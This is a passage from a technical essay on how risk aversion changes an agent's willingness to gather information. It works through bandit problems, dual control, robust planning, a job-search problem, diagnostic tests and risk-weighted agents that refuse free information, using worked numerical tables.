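A searcher who holds an offer of 80 and pays 2 to see another has an 80% chance of finding nothing better and a 20% chance of an improvement that averages 10 before the cost. A risk-neutral searcher is indifferent to this gamble, and a risk-averse one turns it down. In the tiger problem, the same utility function with a = 0.1 almost triples the average number of times the agent listens, because the agent has no safe option there and listening reduces the danger. In the search problem, the offer in hand is safe and searching is the risk. If the searcher could not tell how good an offer was, investigating it might reduce her risk, and the table would no longer be enough to determine how much she looks.

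In some problems the agent can learn about a risky option only by taking it. *Rationally Biased Learning*, a 2017 paper, gives the example of a person who must repeatedly choose between crossing grass that may hide a snake and going to the trouble of avoiding it. He learns how common snakes are only when he crosses. This is a form of the one-armed bandit problem, a repeated choice between a safe option and an uncertain one. The person maximises his expected discounted payoff, so he may stop crossing, and therefore stop learning, without being risk-averse.

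A small example shows what risk aversion adds. A risky option is good with probability p, in which case it pays 10 in every round, and otherwise it loses 10 in every round. The safe option always pays 0, and a single try reveals which kind the risky option is. Over n rounds, an agent that tries it gains 10n if it is good. If it is bad, the agent loses 10 once and switches to the safe option. A CARA agent tries it if

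p × (1 − exp(−10an)) > (1 − p) × (exp(10a) − 1)

The table shows how high p must be before the agent tries the risky option.

| Rounds | Risk-neutral agent | Agent with a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 63.2% |

A discovery is worth more when more rounds remain, so with enough rounds the risk-neutral agent will try almost anything. The risk-averse agent also becomes more willing to experiment, but its threshold never falls below 63.2%. CARA utility has an upper limit, so no gain, however large, can make up for the first loss unless the odds are good. At p = 0.5, this agent chooses the safe option in every round and never learns whether the alternative is better.

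There is little published theory on risk aversion in such problems. *A Central Limit Theorem, Loss Aversion and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the theory of Bayesian bandit models as limited, with one qualification, to risk-neutral agents. A closely related result concerns ambiguity aversion, in which the agent distrusts its own probabilities and guards against unfavourable ones. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021), a decision maker gives up a safe return whenever she experiments with a second project. She experiments only if the value of continuing, minus a penalty for ambiguity, exceeds that return. Greater ambiguity aversion increases the penalty, so she experiments less. The direction is the same as in the table, although distrusting a probability is different from disliking a gamble.

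### Controllers that stop learning

An engineer who must steer a machine without knowing exactly how it responds has a similar problem. Strong actions reveal more about the machine but may send it off course. Feldbaum named this dual control in 1960, because every action both steers the machine and produces data about it. Bar-Shalom and Tse, who developed approximate solutions in the 1970s, used "probing" to mean acting partly to learn.

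Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difficulty with a system whose state is a single number x. In a slightly simplified version,

next x = x + g × u + noise

The controller sees x exactly and chooses an action u to bring it to zero. It does not know g, the strength of its own actions, and its belief about g has mean μ and variance σ². The cost of a step is the squared distance from zero, plus U times the squared action. A naive controller acts as if g were certain to equal μ, while a cautious one minimises the expected cost of the next step:

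Naive: u = −μx ÷ (U + μ²)

Cautious: u = −μx ÷ (U + μ² + σ²)

The only difference is the σ² in the second denominator, which makes the cautious controller act more weakly as its uncertainty grows. But u also affects how much the controller learns about g. If the noise has variance V, observing the next x reduces the variance of the belief about g from σ² to σ²V ÷ (u²σ² + V). The table shows the effect with x = 1, μ = 1, V = 1 and U = 0.

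| Variance of the belief about g | Cautious action | Share of variance removed | Naive action | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 20% | −1 | 50% |
| 9 | −0.1 | 8.3% | −1 | 90% |
| 99 | −0.01 | 1.0% | −1 | 99% |
| 999 | −0.001 | 0.1% | −1 | 99.9% |

The cautious controller learns least when it is most uncertain. As the variance grows without limit, its actions and its learning both shrink to zero, and Klenske and Hennig conclude that it will never learn or act, even when x is far from zero. Watson and colleagues hoped risk-averse control might counteract this effect, known as the turn-off phenomenon. The naive controller learns quickly but takes a large risk to do so. With a variance of 99, its expected squared distance from zero after one step is 99, excluding noise, compared with 0.99 for the cautious controller.

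This is good evidence that cautious behaviour can stop an agent from learning, but weaker evidence against risk-averse objectives. The cautious controller minimises an expected cost, and it fails to learn because it plans only one step ahead. Its action is optimal for the last step of any plan, since it can't use anything it learns then. When Klenske and Hennig have the controller plan two steps ahead and compute the expected cost of each possible first action by sampling, the best first actions lie on either side of zero, so the controller probes.

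The obvious remedy is to plan further ahead, but even the two-step version of this simple system has no closed-form solution, and exact dual control is intractable for most systems. Engineers therefore use approximations. Any approximation that leaves out the future value of learning can bring back the turn-off, whatever the controller's attitude to risk.

### Planning for the worst model

A robust planner handles an uncertain model by working with a range for each probability instead of a single number. It chooses the plan that does best if every probability takes its least favourable value in the range. In *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) study robust agents that can give up an amount c of reward at any step to see the state exactly. They find that wider ranges can make such an agent look less.

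In their example, the agent's first move leads to either a lucky or an unlucky state. The chance p of the unlucky state can be as high as p_max. The agent then chooses between a safe action, which pays 0, and a risky one, which pays 1 in the lucky state and loses 1 in the unlucky state. The unlucky state is never better for the agent, so a robust agent always assumes p = p_max. It has three sensible plans:

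- Play safe without looking, which is worth 0.
- Take the risk without looking, which is worth 1 − 2p.
- Look, and take the risk only in the lucky state, which is worth 1 − p − c.

With c = 0.2, looking is the best plan when p_max is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the agent treats bad luck as so likely that it does not look. Even if the true probability of bad luck were 0.5, and looking would earn 0.3 on average, the agent would not look because its model also allows for a higher probability.

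This result applies directly to risk aversion, because the range Krale and colleagues used in their larger experiments lets each probability rise to at most 1/q times a base value, and taking the worst average over such a range is the same as computing CVaR at level q. If the base probability of the unlucky state is 0.5, a CVaR agent treats it as 0.5 ÷ q, or as 1 if that is smaller. The agent will give up as much as 0.50 in reward for a look at q = 1, 0.33 at q = 0.75, and nothing at q = 0.5. If a look reduces its reward by 0.2, it stops looking once q falls below 0.625.

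Pessimism can also favour looking. In another example from the same paper, the first move leads to one of two states that require different actions. The right action is worth 0.8 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the wrong action is worth nothing. If the agent looks, the worst case is that it always lands in the first state and gets 0.8. If it does not look, the worst case is a 56% chance of the first state, where neither action is worth more than 0.44 on average. The agent will therefore look even if looking reduces its reward by up to 0.36. So a pessimistic agent stops looking when it is convinced that the news will be bad, but may keep looking when the worst case is being unable to tell which state it is in.

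A look in these examples reveals the current state but never narrows the range of probabilities. *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning* (Umenberger, Schön and colleagues, 2019) allows data to narrow the range. Its controller also minimises its worst-case cost, but it plans over several periods and accounts for how the data from each period will affect the range it faces in the next. It can add random variation to its actions to learn, though the best amount would be zero if it planned for a single period. Over several periods, it adds variation that reduces uncertainty in the parameters that most affect the worst-case cost. As with the cautious controller, whether it explores depends on whether its plan includes what it will learn.

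### When looking is dangerous

So far, the agent has known what it would lose by looking and could recover the loss. But a robot that tests whether ice will bear its weight may fall through and be destroyed. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how serious this problem is for asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually do as well as the best possible policy in whatever environment they are in. To be sure of this, such an agent must try everything infinitely often, because something it has stopped trying might be better than what it now does.

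Every conceivable event must therefore eventually either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The agent's destruction is one such event, so an asymptotically optimal agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. The proof assumes that the agent is not in a "heaven" where near-maximal rewards are certain to continue, because it would then have no reason to explore. The conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without this assumption.

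The theorem shows that to stay both safe and capable, an agent must leave some things untried, and so must give up the guarantee of eventually finding the best policy. It does not compare risk-averse agents with risk-neutral ones, but a risk-averse objective is one way to make an agent leave things untried. The agent may also avoid harmless things, since it cannot always tell in advance which ones are harmless.

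*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models this difficulty in mice. The data come from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who put an unfamiliar but harmless object in an arena with no predator and recorded how 26 mice approached it. All the mice began cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Seventeen later switched to a confident approach with the tail exposed, but nine never did.

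In the model, a mouse chooses between staying in its nest and visiting the object for two, three or four steps. It believes that a predator might detect it and that longer visits are more dangerous. A confident approach brings more reward from exploring but makes escape less likely. The mouse updates its belief about the danger after each visit and plans with nested CVaR, which gives extra weight to being caught.

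Each visit without an attack is evidence that visits of that length are safe. But a mouse that stays for only two steps learns nothing about the additional danger of a third or fourth. The model fits the timid mice with low values of q and strong initial beliefs that long visits are dangerous. These mice make short, cautious visits, so their estimate of the danger hardly changes. The reward for exploring runs down before they gain confidence, and then they visit less often. The model implies that even the most timid mouse would eventually approach confidently, though this might take a very long time.

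This shows how risk aversion could prevent an agent from discovering that something is safe, but it does not show that risk aversion made these mice timid. Shen and Dayan could not separate a low q from a pessimistic initial belief, because either can compensate for the other in the fit. A risk-neutral version of the model in which only the initial beliefs differ between mice fits the behaviour equally well, while a version in which only q differs does not.

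### Budgeting for exploration

If a cautious objective can make an agent look too little, designers can set how much it may look separately from how cautiously it acts. Krale and colleagues propose a simple way to do this, called measurement leniency. The agent chooses its other actions for the worst case but may take extra looks that would be worthwhile under a less pessimistic model. Each extra look lowers the agent's reward by at most c, so if the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the worst-case loss from these looks is at most c ÷ (1 − γ). With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, that is 0.2.

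Krale and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze, with planners that assumed a confidence level of 0.6, where 1 means no uncertainty about the model. Two lenient planners, which used an average or an optimistic model to value extra looks, did slightly worse than the stricter planners when the real maze was about as unfavourable as they had assumed. When the real level was above 0.7, the lenient planners did better because they looked more often and could exploit the better conditions. In a larger simulation of a drone in a corridor, with 39,204 states, leniency made no significant difference. Krale and colleagues leave open whether it matters in realistic settings.

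Exploration can also come before control. In *Sequential learning and control*, Venkatasubramanian, Köhler and colleagues (2023) first drive an uncertain system with a combination of sine waves, choosing the amplitudes to use as little energy as possible while guaranteeing enough data for the later controller to meet its performance target. A robust controller then takes over, and it can be as cautious as the task requires because the necessary learning is already done.

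More recent work again combines exploration with the mission but gives exploration its own limits. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of adding a weighted information bonus to the objective. The results can be sensitive to the weight, and the bonus may keep the system exploring after further learning has stopped improving the mission. The paper also criticises robust planners that keep a fixed range of uncertainty, because these stay conservative and do not work out when exploring would help.

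Each time it replans, Naveed and colleagues' method, Dual-gatekeeper, first computes a plan for the mission alone. It then generates several manoeuvres that would reveal information about the unknown parameters, and pairs each with a backup plan that continues the mission without exploring. It keeps only the pairs in which both plans pass a safety check. Next, it estimates how much worse each remaining manoeuvre would be for the mission than its backup, and discards those that would push the total loss from exploration over a preset limit. From the rest, it picks the manoeuvre with the highest score for predicted reduction in uncertainty, with earlier reductions scoring higher. If none is left, the system takes a verified backup or continues with the plan it was already following. Naveed and colleagues apply the method to a quadrotor with unknown aerodynamic drag and to a racing car with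 unknown tyre friction.

This answers much of the argument that caution prevents learning. However strict the designer makes the safety check, the system still explores whenever a manoeuvre passes it and fits the budget. But if every informative manoeuvre fails the check, the system learns only what it happens to observe during the mission. A safer way to gather information, such as asking a person, might help in that case.

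The budget limits only the predicted cost of exploration. Naveed and colleagues point out that the actual cost may be higher, because it depends on parameters the system has yet to learn. The step that generates the manoeuvres also still uses a weighted information bonus, so the designer has to decide how much the information is worth, although the bonus no longer determines which manoeuvres the system may carry out. And because the method ranks manoeuvres by how much uncertainty they remove, it may use its budget to learn parameters that make little difference to the mission.

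## The case that the effect depends on what the agent would do without looking

A moderate increase in risk aversion makes a CARA agent listen more in the tiger problem but look at fewer offers in the job search. The effect depends on what the agent would do without looking. The tiger agent would have to open a door at random, while the searcher would keep the offer she already holds. Decision analysts have studied this dependence since the 1970s, mostly in problems where an agent either accepts or rejects a single gamble.

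Gould (1974), in *Risk, stochastic preference, and the value of information*, showed that making a situation more uncertain does not always make information about it more valuable. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some properties of an information source affect its value in a consistent direction, but that properties of the decision and the decision maker do not. In particular, he proved that greater risk aversion does not consistently raise or lower the value of information across all decision problems. This rules out a universal answer, but definite answers may still exist within narrower classes of problems.

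### The price of a look

The most an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) would give up to look before acting is the certainty equivalent of choosing after a free look, minus the certainty equivalent of the action it would take without looking.

In the one-look problem, the project pays 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. Accepting it without looking has a certainty equivalent of

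−(1/a) × ln(0.7 × exp(−10a) + 0.3 × exp(10a))

and declining is worth 0. The default action is whichever of these is greater. After a free perfect look, the agent gets 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, so the certainty equivalent is

−(1/a) × ln(0.7 × exp(−10a) + 0.3)

The table gives the results, with each figure rounded separately.

| a | Default action | Worth of the default | Worth after a free look | Price of the look |
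|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accept | 4.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.05 | Accept | 1.69 | 6.44 | 4.76 |
| 0.085 | Indifferent | 0 | 6.03 | 6.03 |
| 0.1 | Decline | 0 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| 0.2 | Decline | 0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| 0.5 | Decline | 0 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 1 | Decline | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The price doubles as a rises from 0 to ln(7/3) ÷ 10, or about 0.085, and then falls towards zero. At the peak, the log-odds of success equal a times the stake, so the agent is indifferent between accepting and declining.

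Below the peak, the agent would accept the project without looking. Looking replaces a possible loss of 10 with 0 and leaves the possible gain unchanged, so it works like insurance, which more risk-averse agents pay more for. Above the peak, the agent would decline the project without looking. Looking then replaces a sure 0 with a 70% chance of 10, and more risk-averse agents pay less for this because it works like a lottery ticket. In the investor model of Cabrales and colleagues, everyone's default is to invest in nothing, so the price only falls as risk aversion rises.

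Suppose the look costs 4. An agent with *a* below about 0.03 accepts the project without looking, one with *a* between 0.03 and 0.26 buys the look, and one with *a* above 0.26 declines without looking. Someone who saw only that an agent did not look could not tell whether it was too bold or too cautious.

How the agent pays also matters, a point Nadiminti and colleagues examined in 1996. The prices in the table are fees that the agent pays whatever the look reveals, so after bad news it is worse off than if it had declined without looking. If it pays only when the project turns out to be good, it will pay at most 4.29 at a = 0, 7.55 at a = 0.05 and 10 at a = 0.085. The maximum stays at 10 for any larger a, because the agent can no longer end up below zero. The fall in the price of the look therefore comes from the risk of paying and then getting bad news.

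### Looks that can be wrong

Risk aversion can make an imperfect look worthless. In the one-look problem, a good result from a look that is correct 85% of the time raises the project's chance of success from 70% to 93%. The agent accepts the project only if the log-odds of success exceed its risk aversion, a, times the stake. A 93% chance gives log-odds of 2.58, so an agent with risk aversion above 0.258 declines even after a good result. Because the look cannot change its choice, the agent will not pay for it.

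| a | Price of a perfect look | Price of an 85% look | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 4.76 | 2.90 | 61% |
| 0.085 | 6.03 | 3.88 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 5.84 | 3.55 | 61% |
| 0.2 | 4.65 | 1.29 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 0 | 0% |

Such an agent may still value several looks taken together. At a = 0.3, a single 85% look is worth nothing, but two independent ones together are worth 1.44. Two good results raise the chance of success to 98.7%, which is enough for the agent to accept. An agent that valued each look without considering that it could take another would therefore gather too little information by its own standard.

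Bickel derives an exact formula for the value of an imperfect look when the agent has CARA utility and the project's value and the signal are normally distributed. He finds that an imperfect look is worth most relative to a perfect one when the agent is indifferent between accepting and rejecting the project. If the signal's correlation with the project's value is ρ, a risk-averse or risk-neutral agent never values the signal at more than ρ times the value of perfect information.

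Bickel's example is an oil company that can drill a well or walk away with nothing. The well is worth $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Before deciding, the company can buy a seismic survey that costs $2 million and whose result has a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value. He measures risk aversion by risk tolerance, 1/a, which is $100 million for this company.

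| Risk tolerance | Default | Price of perfect information | Price of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (risk-neutral) | Drill | $3.96 million | $0.84 million |
| $100 million | Drill | $4.90 million | $1.26 million |
| $20 million | Indifferent | $9.66 million | $4.40 million |

At a risk tolerance of $100 million, the survey is not worth its cost. Bickel concludes that no level of risk aversion would make it worthwhile, because he puts its highest possible value at $1.86 million. But his formula gives the $4.40 million in the last row. By that formula, the company should buy the survey if its risk tolerance is between about $12 million and $44 million. Above that range, it would drill without the survey, and below it, it would neither buy the survey nor drill.

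### What the theorems cover

The pattern in the one-look problem is partly general. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Mehrez, 1985) shows that when a project is worth zero or less on average, a risk-averse agent will never pay more for perfect information about it than a risk-neutral agent will. Neither agent gains by accepting such a project without information. Perfect information turns the project into a gamble that pays its value when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A risk-neutral agent will pay up to the average of this gamble. If a risk-averse agent paid that much, it would face a gamble with an average of zero, which it likes no better than keeping its money.

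In *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information*, Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013) compare any two agents where one is more risk-averse than the other. They assume each agent starts with a known amount of wealth and either accepts or rejects an uncertain investment. They consider both perfect information and partition information, which reveals only which part of the range of possible outcomes contains the actual one.

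| Without information | Perfect information | Partition information |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents reject | The more averse agent values it less | The more averse agent values it less |
| Both agents accept or are indifferent | The more averse agent values it more | Either agent may value it more |

These results do not cover pairs in which one agent would accept without looking and the other would decline. In those pairs, either agent can be willing to pay more for a look. In the one-look problem, an agent with a = 0.05 would accept without looking and will pay up to 4.76 for a perfect look. Agents with a = 0.1 and a = 0.2 would both decline, but the first will pay more than that (5.84) and the second less (4.65).

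The exception for partition information matters because real observations rarely reveal everything. Suppose a project pays 10 with probability 0.8, loses 4 with probability 0.19 and loses 20 with probability 0.01. The agent can find out only whether the loss of 4 will occur. A risk-neutral agent will pay up to 0.76 for this, an agent with a = 0.15 will pay up to 1.62, and one with a = 0.18 will pay up to 1.42. Although all three would accept the project without looking, the price they will pay rises and then falls as a increases.

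The price falls because the agent can still lose 20 after looking, and the fee adds to that loss. At a = 0.18, this is the loss the agent cares about most, and looking protects the agent only from a loss it cares about less. The default action therefore determines the direction of the effect only if looking removes the danger that makes the agent cautious.

*Risk Aversion, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (Smith and Ulu, 2017) gives a starker example. A decision maker with $23.002 is considering a technology that has a 57% chance of gaining her $25, a 35% chance of losing her $10.55 and an 8% chance of losing her $20. She can first pay $3 for an imperfect signal. A positive signal would cut the chance of the $20 loss from 8% to about 3%. But if she paid for the signal, adopted the technology and still lost $20, she would have only $0.002 left.

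A decision maker with utility ln(w), where w is her final wealth, adopts the technology immediately. With utility ln(1 + w), which is less risk-averse, she pays for the signal first. The more risk-averse decision maker doesn't buy the signal because its price could ruin her if the outcome is bad. Smith and Ulu show that similar reversals can occur without extreme risk aversion. Suppose an agent is indifferent between looking first and adopting immediately, and only looking can lead to the worst outcome. Lowering the utility of that outcome alone makes the agent more risk-averse, and it then adopts without looking.

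### The tiger problem with an exit

Giving the agent a new option can also change its default. Suppose the tiger agent can leave at any time instead of opening a door. Leaving gives a reward of 0, and each listen still subtracts 1. Without listening, every agent now leaves, since even a risk-neutral agent expects to lose 45 by guessing.

The best plan follows from the earlier results. Under CARA, past spending on listening does not affect later choices, so if listening is worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile whenever the evidence is evenly balanced again. Evenly balanced evidence is also the agent's worst position, so an agent that starts listening never uses the exit. The agent therefore compares the certainty equivalent of its best listening plan with 0 and leaves at once if the plan is worth less.

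The table compares the two versions of the problem. The "right to listen" lets the agent listen as often as it likes, for the usual 1 each time, and its price is the most the agent would pay for it before starting.

| a | Average hearings, no exit | Average hearings, with exit | Price of the right to listen, no exit | Price of the right to listen, with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 50.2 | 5.16 |
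| 0.02 | 5.70 | 5.70 | 74.4 | 3.85 |
| 0.05 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 88.1 | 1.84 |
| 0.07 | 8.57 | 8.57 | 90.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 11.43 | 0 | 90.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 20.00 | 0 | 82.8 | 0 |

When an exit is available, the agent with a = 0.05 still listens until it has a lead of five, but the agent with a = 0.1 leaves without listening. The agent never listens when a is above about 0.072, though just below that level it listens twice as often as a risk-neutral agent would.

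The last column also shows that the value of information and the amount an agent gathers can move in opposite directions. As a rises from 0 to 0.07, the right to listen loses almost all its value, but the average number of hearings doubles. The exit is worth 0 to every agent, while the listening plan is a gamble that becomes less attractive as a rises. An agent that still prefers the gamble needs stronger evidence before it opens a door, so it listens for longer. An experiment that measured only how long the listening agents listened would miss the agents that took the exit instead.

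The accuracy of the look also matters. A perfect look would guarantee the prize of 10, so with an exit, every agent would give up to 10 in reward for it, whatever its risk aversion. Without an exit, a risk-neutral agent would give up to 55 and an agent with a = 0.1 would give up to 103. With the exit, risk aversion makes the agent abandon listening only because listening is a gamble, which may take a long time and still end with the tiger.

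A designer who gives a cautious agent a safe fallback protects it from having to guess, but can also remove its reason to find out which door is safe.

### Repeated looks at a single option

The exit result also holds outside the tiger problem. In Smith and Ulu's model, a decision maker can adopt a technology of uncertain benefit, reject it, or pay for another signal and then face the same choice again. They prove that if rejecting is best for one decision maker, it is also best for any more risk-averse one with the same beliefs and wealth. Rejecting is worth the same to both, but adopting and paying for another signal are gambles, which are worth less to the more risk-averse one.

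Comparing adoption with further looking is harder, since risk aversion lowers the value of both. Smith and Ulu prove that whenever adopting is best for a CARA decision maker, it is also best for a risk-neutral one, provided that higher signals are consistently better news about the technology. So compared with a risk-neutral decision maker, a CARA one rejects sooner and adopts later, and the range of beliefs at which it keeps looking shifts towards more favourable prospects. The adoption result does not extend to every pair of CARA decision makers, and it can fail for other risk-averse utility functions.

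The one-look problem shows how far this range can move. Suppose a perfect look reduces the agent's payoff by 1, the stake is fixed at 10, and the project's chance of success varies.

| a | The agent looks if the chance of success is between | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% and 90% | 80 points |
| 0.05 | 12.4% and 95.1% | 83 points |
| 0.1 | 15.1% and 97.7% | 83 points |
| 0.5 | 39.6% and 99.997% | 60 points |
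| 1 | 63.2% and almost 100% | 37 points |

A risk-averse agent checks projects that a risk-neutral agent would accept without checking. It also rejects some projects without checking them when a risk-neutral agent would check. Overall, it checks more often than the risk-neutral agent if most of the projects it meets are very likely to succeed, and less often if most are very unlikely to succeed.

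Smith and Ulu give an example in which a technology's benefit lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and each signal about it costs 0.01. The decision maker starts with a wealth of 1.06 and slightly favourable beliefs about the technology. In one sequence of mostly negative signals, a risk-neutral decision maker sees six signals before rejecting the technology. A risk-averse one, with a risk tolerance of one-sixth of her wealth, rejects it after the first negative signal. In this sequence, the risk-averse decision maker still looks before deciding, but she gathers much less information.

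Better prospects can also make an agent look when it would otherwise adopt at once. In the example with $23.002, Smith and Ulu remove the 8% chance of losing $20 and raise the chances of the other two outcomes. The decision maker with utility ln(w) then pays for the signal instead of adopting immediately, because paying can no longer leave her close to ruin. Smith and Ulu show that such a reversal cannot happen if the agent's absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer and the agent is not too risk-averse in its worst outcomes. CARA agents satisfy the condition when there is no discounting.

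Discounting can give an agent a reason to delay even when it is not gathering information. If the agent discounts later gains and losses, postponing a gamble makes both smaller in present value. Smith and Ulu point out that a risk-averse decision maker may therefore prefer to wait for a while even if she learns nothing in the meantime.

### Diagnostic tests

In medicine, the default varies with the patient. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, consider a patient who has a disease with probability p and must decide whether to be treated. Treatment adds b to the health of a sick patient and takes c from the health of a healthy one, but it never makes a healthy patient worse off than a sick one. A perfect test would reveal whether the patient is sick. They measure the test's value by how much health the patient would give up to have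 it.

In this problem, acting is the cautious choice. Treatment improves the worse outcome and worsens the better one, so it narrows the gap between them. More risk-averse patients therefore accept treatment at a lower probability of disease.

If the patient would go untreated without a test, the test helps by leading to treatment when she is sick. This improves the worse outcome, so a more risk-averse patient values the test more. If she would be treated without a test, the test helps by sparing her the side effects when she is healthy. This improves the better outcome and widens the gap between the outcomes, so a more risk-averse patient values the test less.

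Bleichrodt and colleagues prove that, for any two patients, the more risk-averse one values the test more when the probability of disease is below a single cutoff and less when it is above. This cutoff lies between the two patients' thresholds for accepting treatment.

Suppose a sick patient has 10 years of healthy life left without treatment and 20 with it, and a healthy patient has 40 without treatment and 30 with it. A risk-neutral patient accepts treatment when the probability of disease is above 50%, while a CARA patient with a = 0.1 accepts it above 11.9%.

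| Probability of disease | Years the risk-neutral patient would give up | Years the patient with a = 0.1 would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 5.74 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| 40% | 4.00 | 2.55 |
| 60% | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 0.55 |

The two patients value the test equally when the probability of disease is about 32%. The intuition that cautious people want more tests is right for rare diseases, but a cautious patient would get treated for a common disease even without a test, so the test is less useful to her.

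This explains the inverse-U pattern that earlier medical studies found, in which the value of a test first rises and then falls as the patient becomes more risk-averse. The value peaks at the point where greater risk aversion switches the default from no treatment to treatment. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that the earlier studies established the pattern only in special cases, such as CARA utility or particular numerical examples. Their proof covers any increasing and concave utility function, but only for perfect tests, and they leave imperfect tests for later work.

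The value of the test doesn't rise and then fall for every patient as risk aversion increases. In the example, a risk-neutral patient with a 60% probability of disease already accepts treatment, so the value of the test falls from the start. The value rises only if the patient would take the risky option when she is not very risk-averse, and it falls only if more risk aversion makes her give up that option.

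Bleichrodt and colleagues also propose an "ex post" measure of value that always rises with risk aversion. It compares the patient's uncertain situation before the test with the certain health she has after each result. The value is the average gain from good news minus the average loss from bad news. At a 60% probability of disease in the example, the ex post value rises from 4.00 for the risk-neutral patient to 5.09 for the patient with a = 0.1, while the usual measure falls from 4.00 to 1.33.

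The ex post measure counts the removal of uncertainty as a benefit in itself, so it gives a test a positive value even when no treatment exists. A patient who maximises expected utility over her health would give up nothing for such a test, because it would not change her chances of any outcome. The usual measure is the right one for predicting whether an agent of this kind will gather information.

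The analysis also assumes that patients care only about their health, not about how it feels to know the result. Bleichrodt and colleagues point out that a test can have negative value in models with anxiety, or in theories of choice that do not use expected utility.

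## The case that some risk-averse agents refuse free information

So far, every agent that declined to gather information would have lost something by gathering it, such as money, time or its own safety. By Good's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility has no other reason to refuse. The theorem does not cover agents that maximise Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which give bad outcomes extra weight. Such an agent will sometimes pay to avoid information that is free, harmless and relevant to its choice.

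### A lottery with 100 tickets

Campbell-Moore and Salow show this with a version of a choice that the economist Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. An agent holds one of 100 equally likely tickets and chooses between two payout schemes for the tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

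Suppose the agent follows Buchak's rule with r(x) = x², and its utility is linear in money. The safe option is worth 1,000. The risky option pays at least $1,000 with probability 0.99 and pays $2,000 with probability 0.10, so it is worth

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 980.1 + 10 = 990.1

The agent therefore takes the safe option. Suppose someone offers to tell it, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. If it is, the risky option pays $2,000 with probability 10/11, which the agent values at (10/11)² × 2,000 = 1,652.9, so it will switch to that option. An agent that accepts the offer will therefore get $0 on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. These are the same payoffs as the risky option, which the agent values at 990.1 before it learns anything about its ticket. It therefore prefers to refuse the information and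 would pay up to $9.90 to avoid it.

An expected-utility maximiser can't get into this position. Tickets 12 to 100 add the same amount to the expected utility of both options, so the agent prefers the safe option if 0.11 × u(1,000) is greater than 0.01 × u(0) + 0.10 × u(2,000). Dividing both sides by 0.11 gives the comparison it would make after learning that its ticket is one of the first 11, so this news never reverses its choice.

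Under Buchak's rule the other 89 tickets do not cancel, because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among all the outcomes. Before the news, the losing ticket has a weight of 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199, and the ten winning tickets together have a weight of only 0.01. Once the agent learns that its ticket is one of the first 11, the losing ticket has a weight of 0.174 and the winning tickets together have a weight of 0.826.

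Good's proof fails here at its first step, which splits the value of choosing now into a sum over observations. That step requires the value of an act to equal the average of its values after each observation. For the risky option, this average is 0.11 × 1,652.9 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 1,071.8, but its value under Buchak's rule is 990.1.

Many people share the preferences behind this refusal. They take the safe option in the table but would take the risky one if tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under both options. The agent with r(x) = x² has the same preferences, since it values the risky option at 20 and the safe one at 12.1 in that second choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that anyone with this pair of preferences will want to avoid the news in one of the two choices. This agent avoids it in the first. In the second, it takes the risky option with or without the news, so the news does no harm.

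### Evidence that misleads

In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) attributes such refusals to the risk of misleading evidence. As Campbell-Moore and Salow explain her idea, evidence misleads an agent in practice if it justifies an act that turns out worse than what the agent would have done without it. In the lottery, learning that its ticket is one of the first 11 misleads the agent if it holds ticket 1 and helps it if it holds any of the other ten. For an expected-utility maximiser, the possible help always makes up for the risk of being misled. But the agent with r(x) = x² counts the 1% chance of losing $1,000 as 19.9 and the 10% chance of gaining $1,000 as only 10.

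A perfect look never misleads an agent, because it reveals the exact state. The agent can then choose the best act for that state, so in every state it does at least as well as it would have without looking. The agent in the lottery would therefore accept an offer to reveal the exact ticket number, which would raise the value of its position from 1,000 to 1,010.

In the one-look problem, whether the agent refuses information depends on the information's accuracy. The project pays 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 10 otherwise. With r(x) = x², accepting it is worth −10 + 0.49 × 20 = −0.2, so the agent declines by default.

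| Accuracy of the look | Chance of success after a good result | Choice after a good result | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.0% | Decline | 0 |
| 55% | 74.0% | Accept | −1.04 |
| 60% | 77.8% | Accept | −0.49 |
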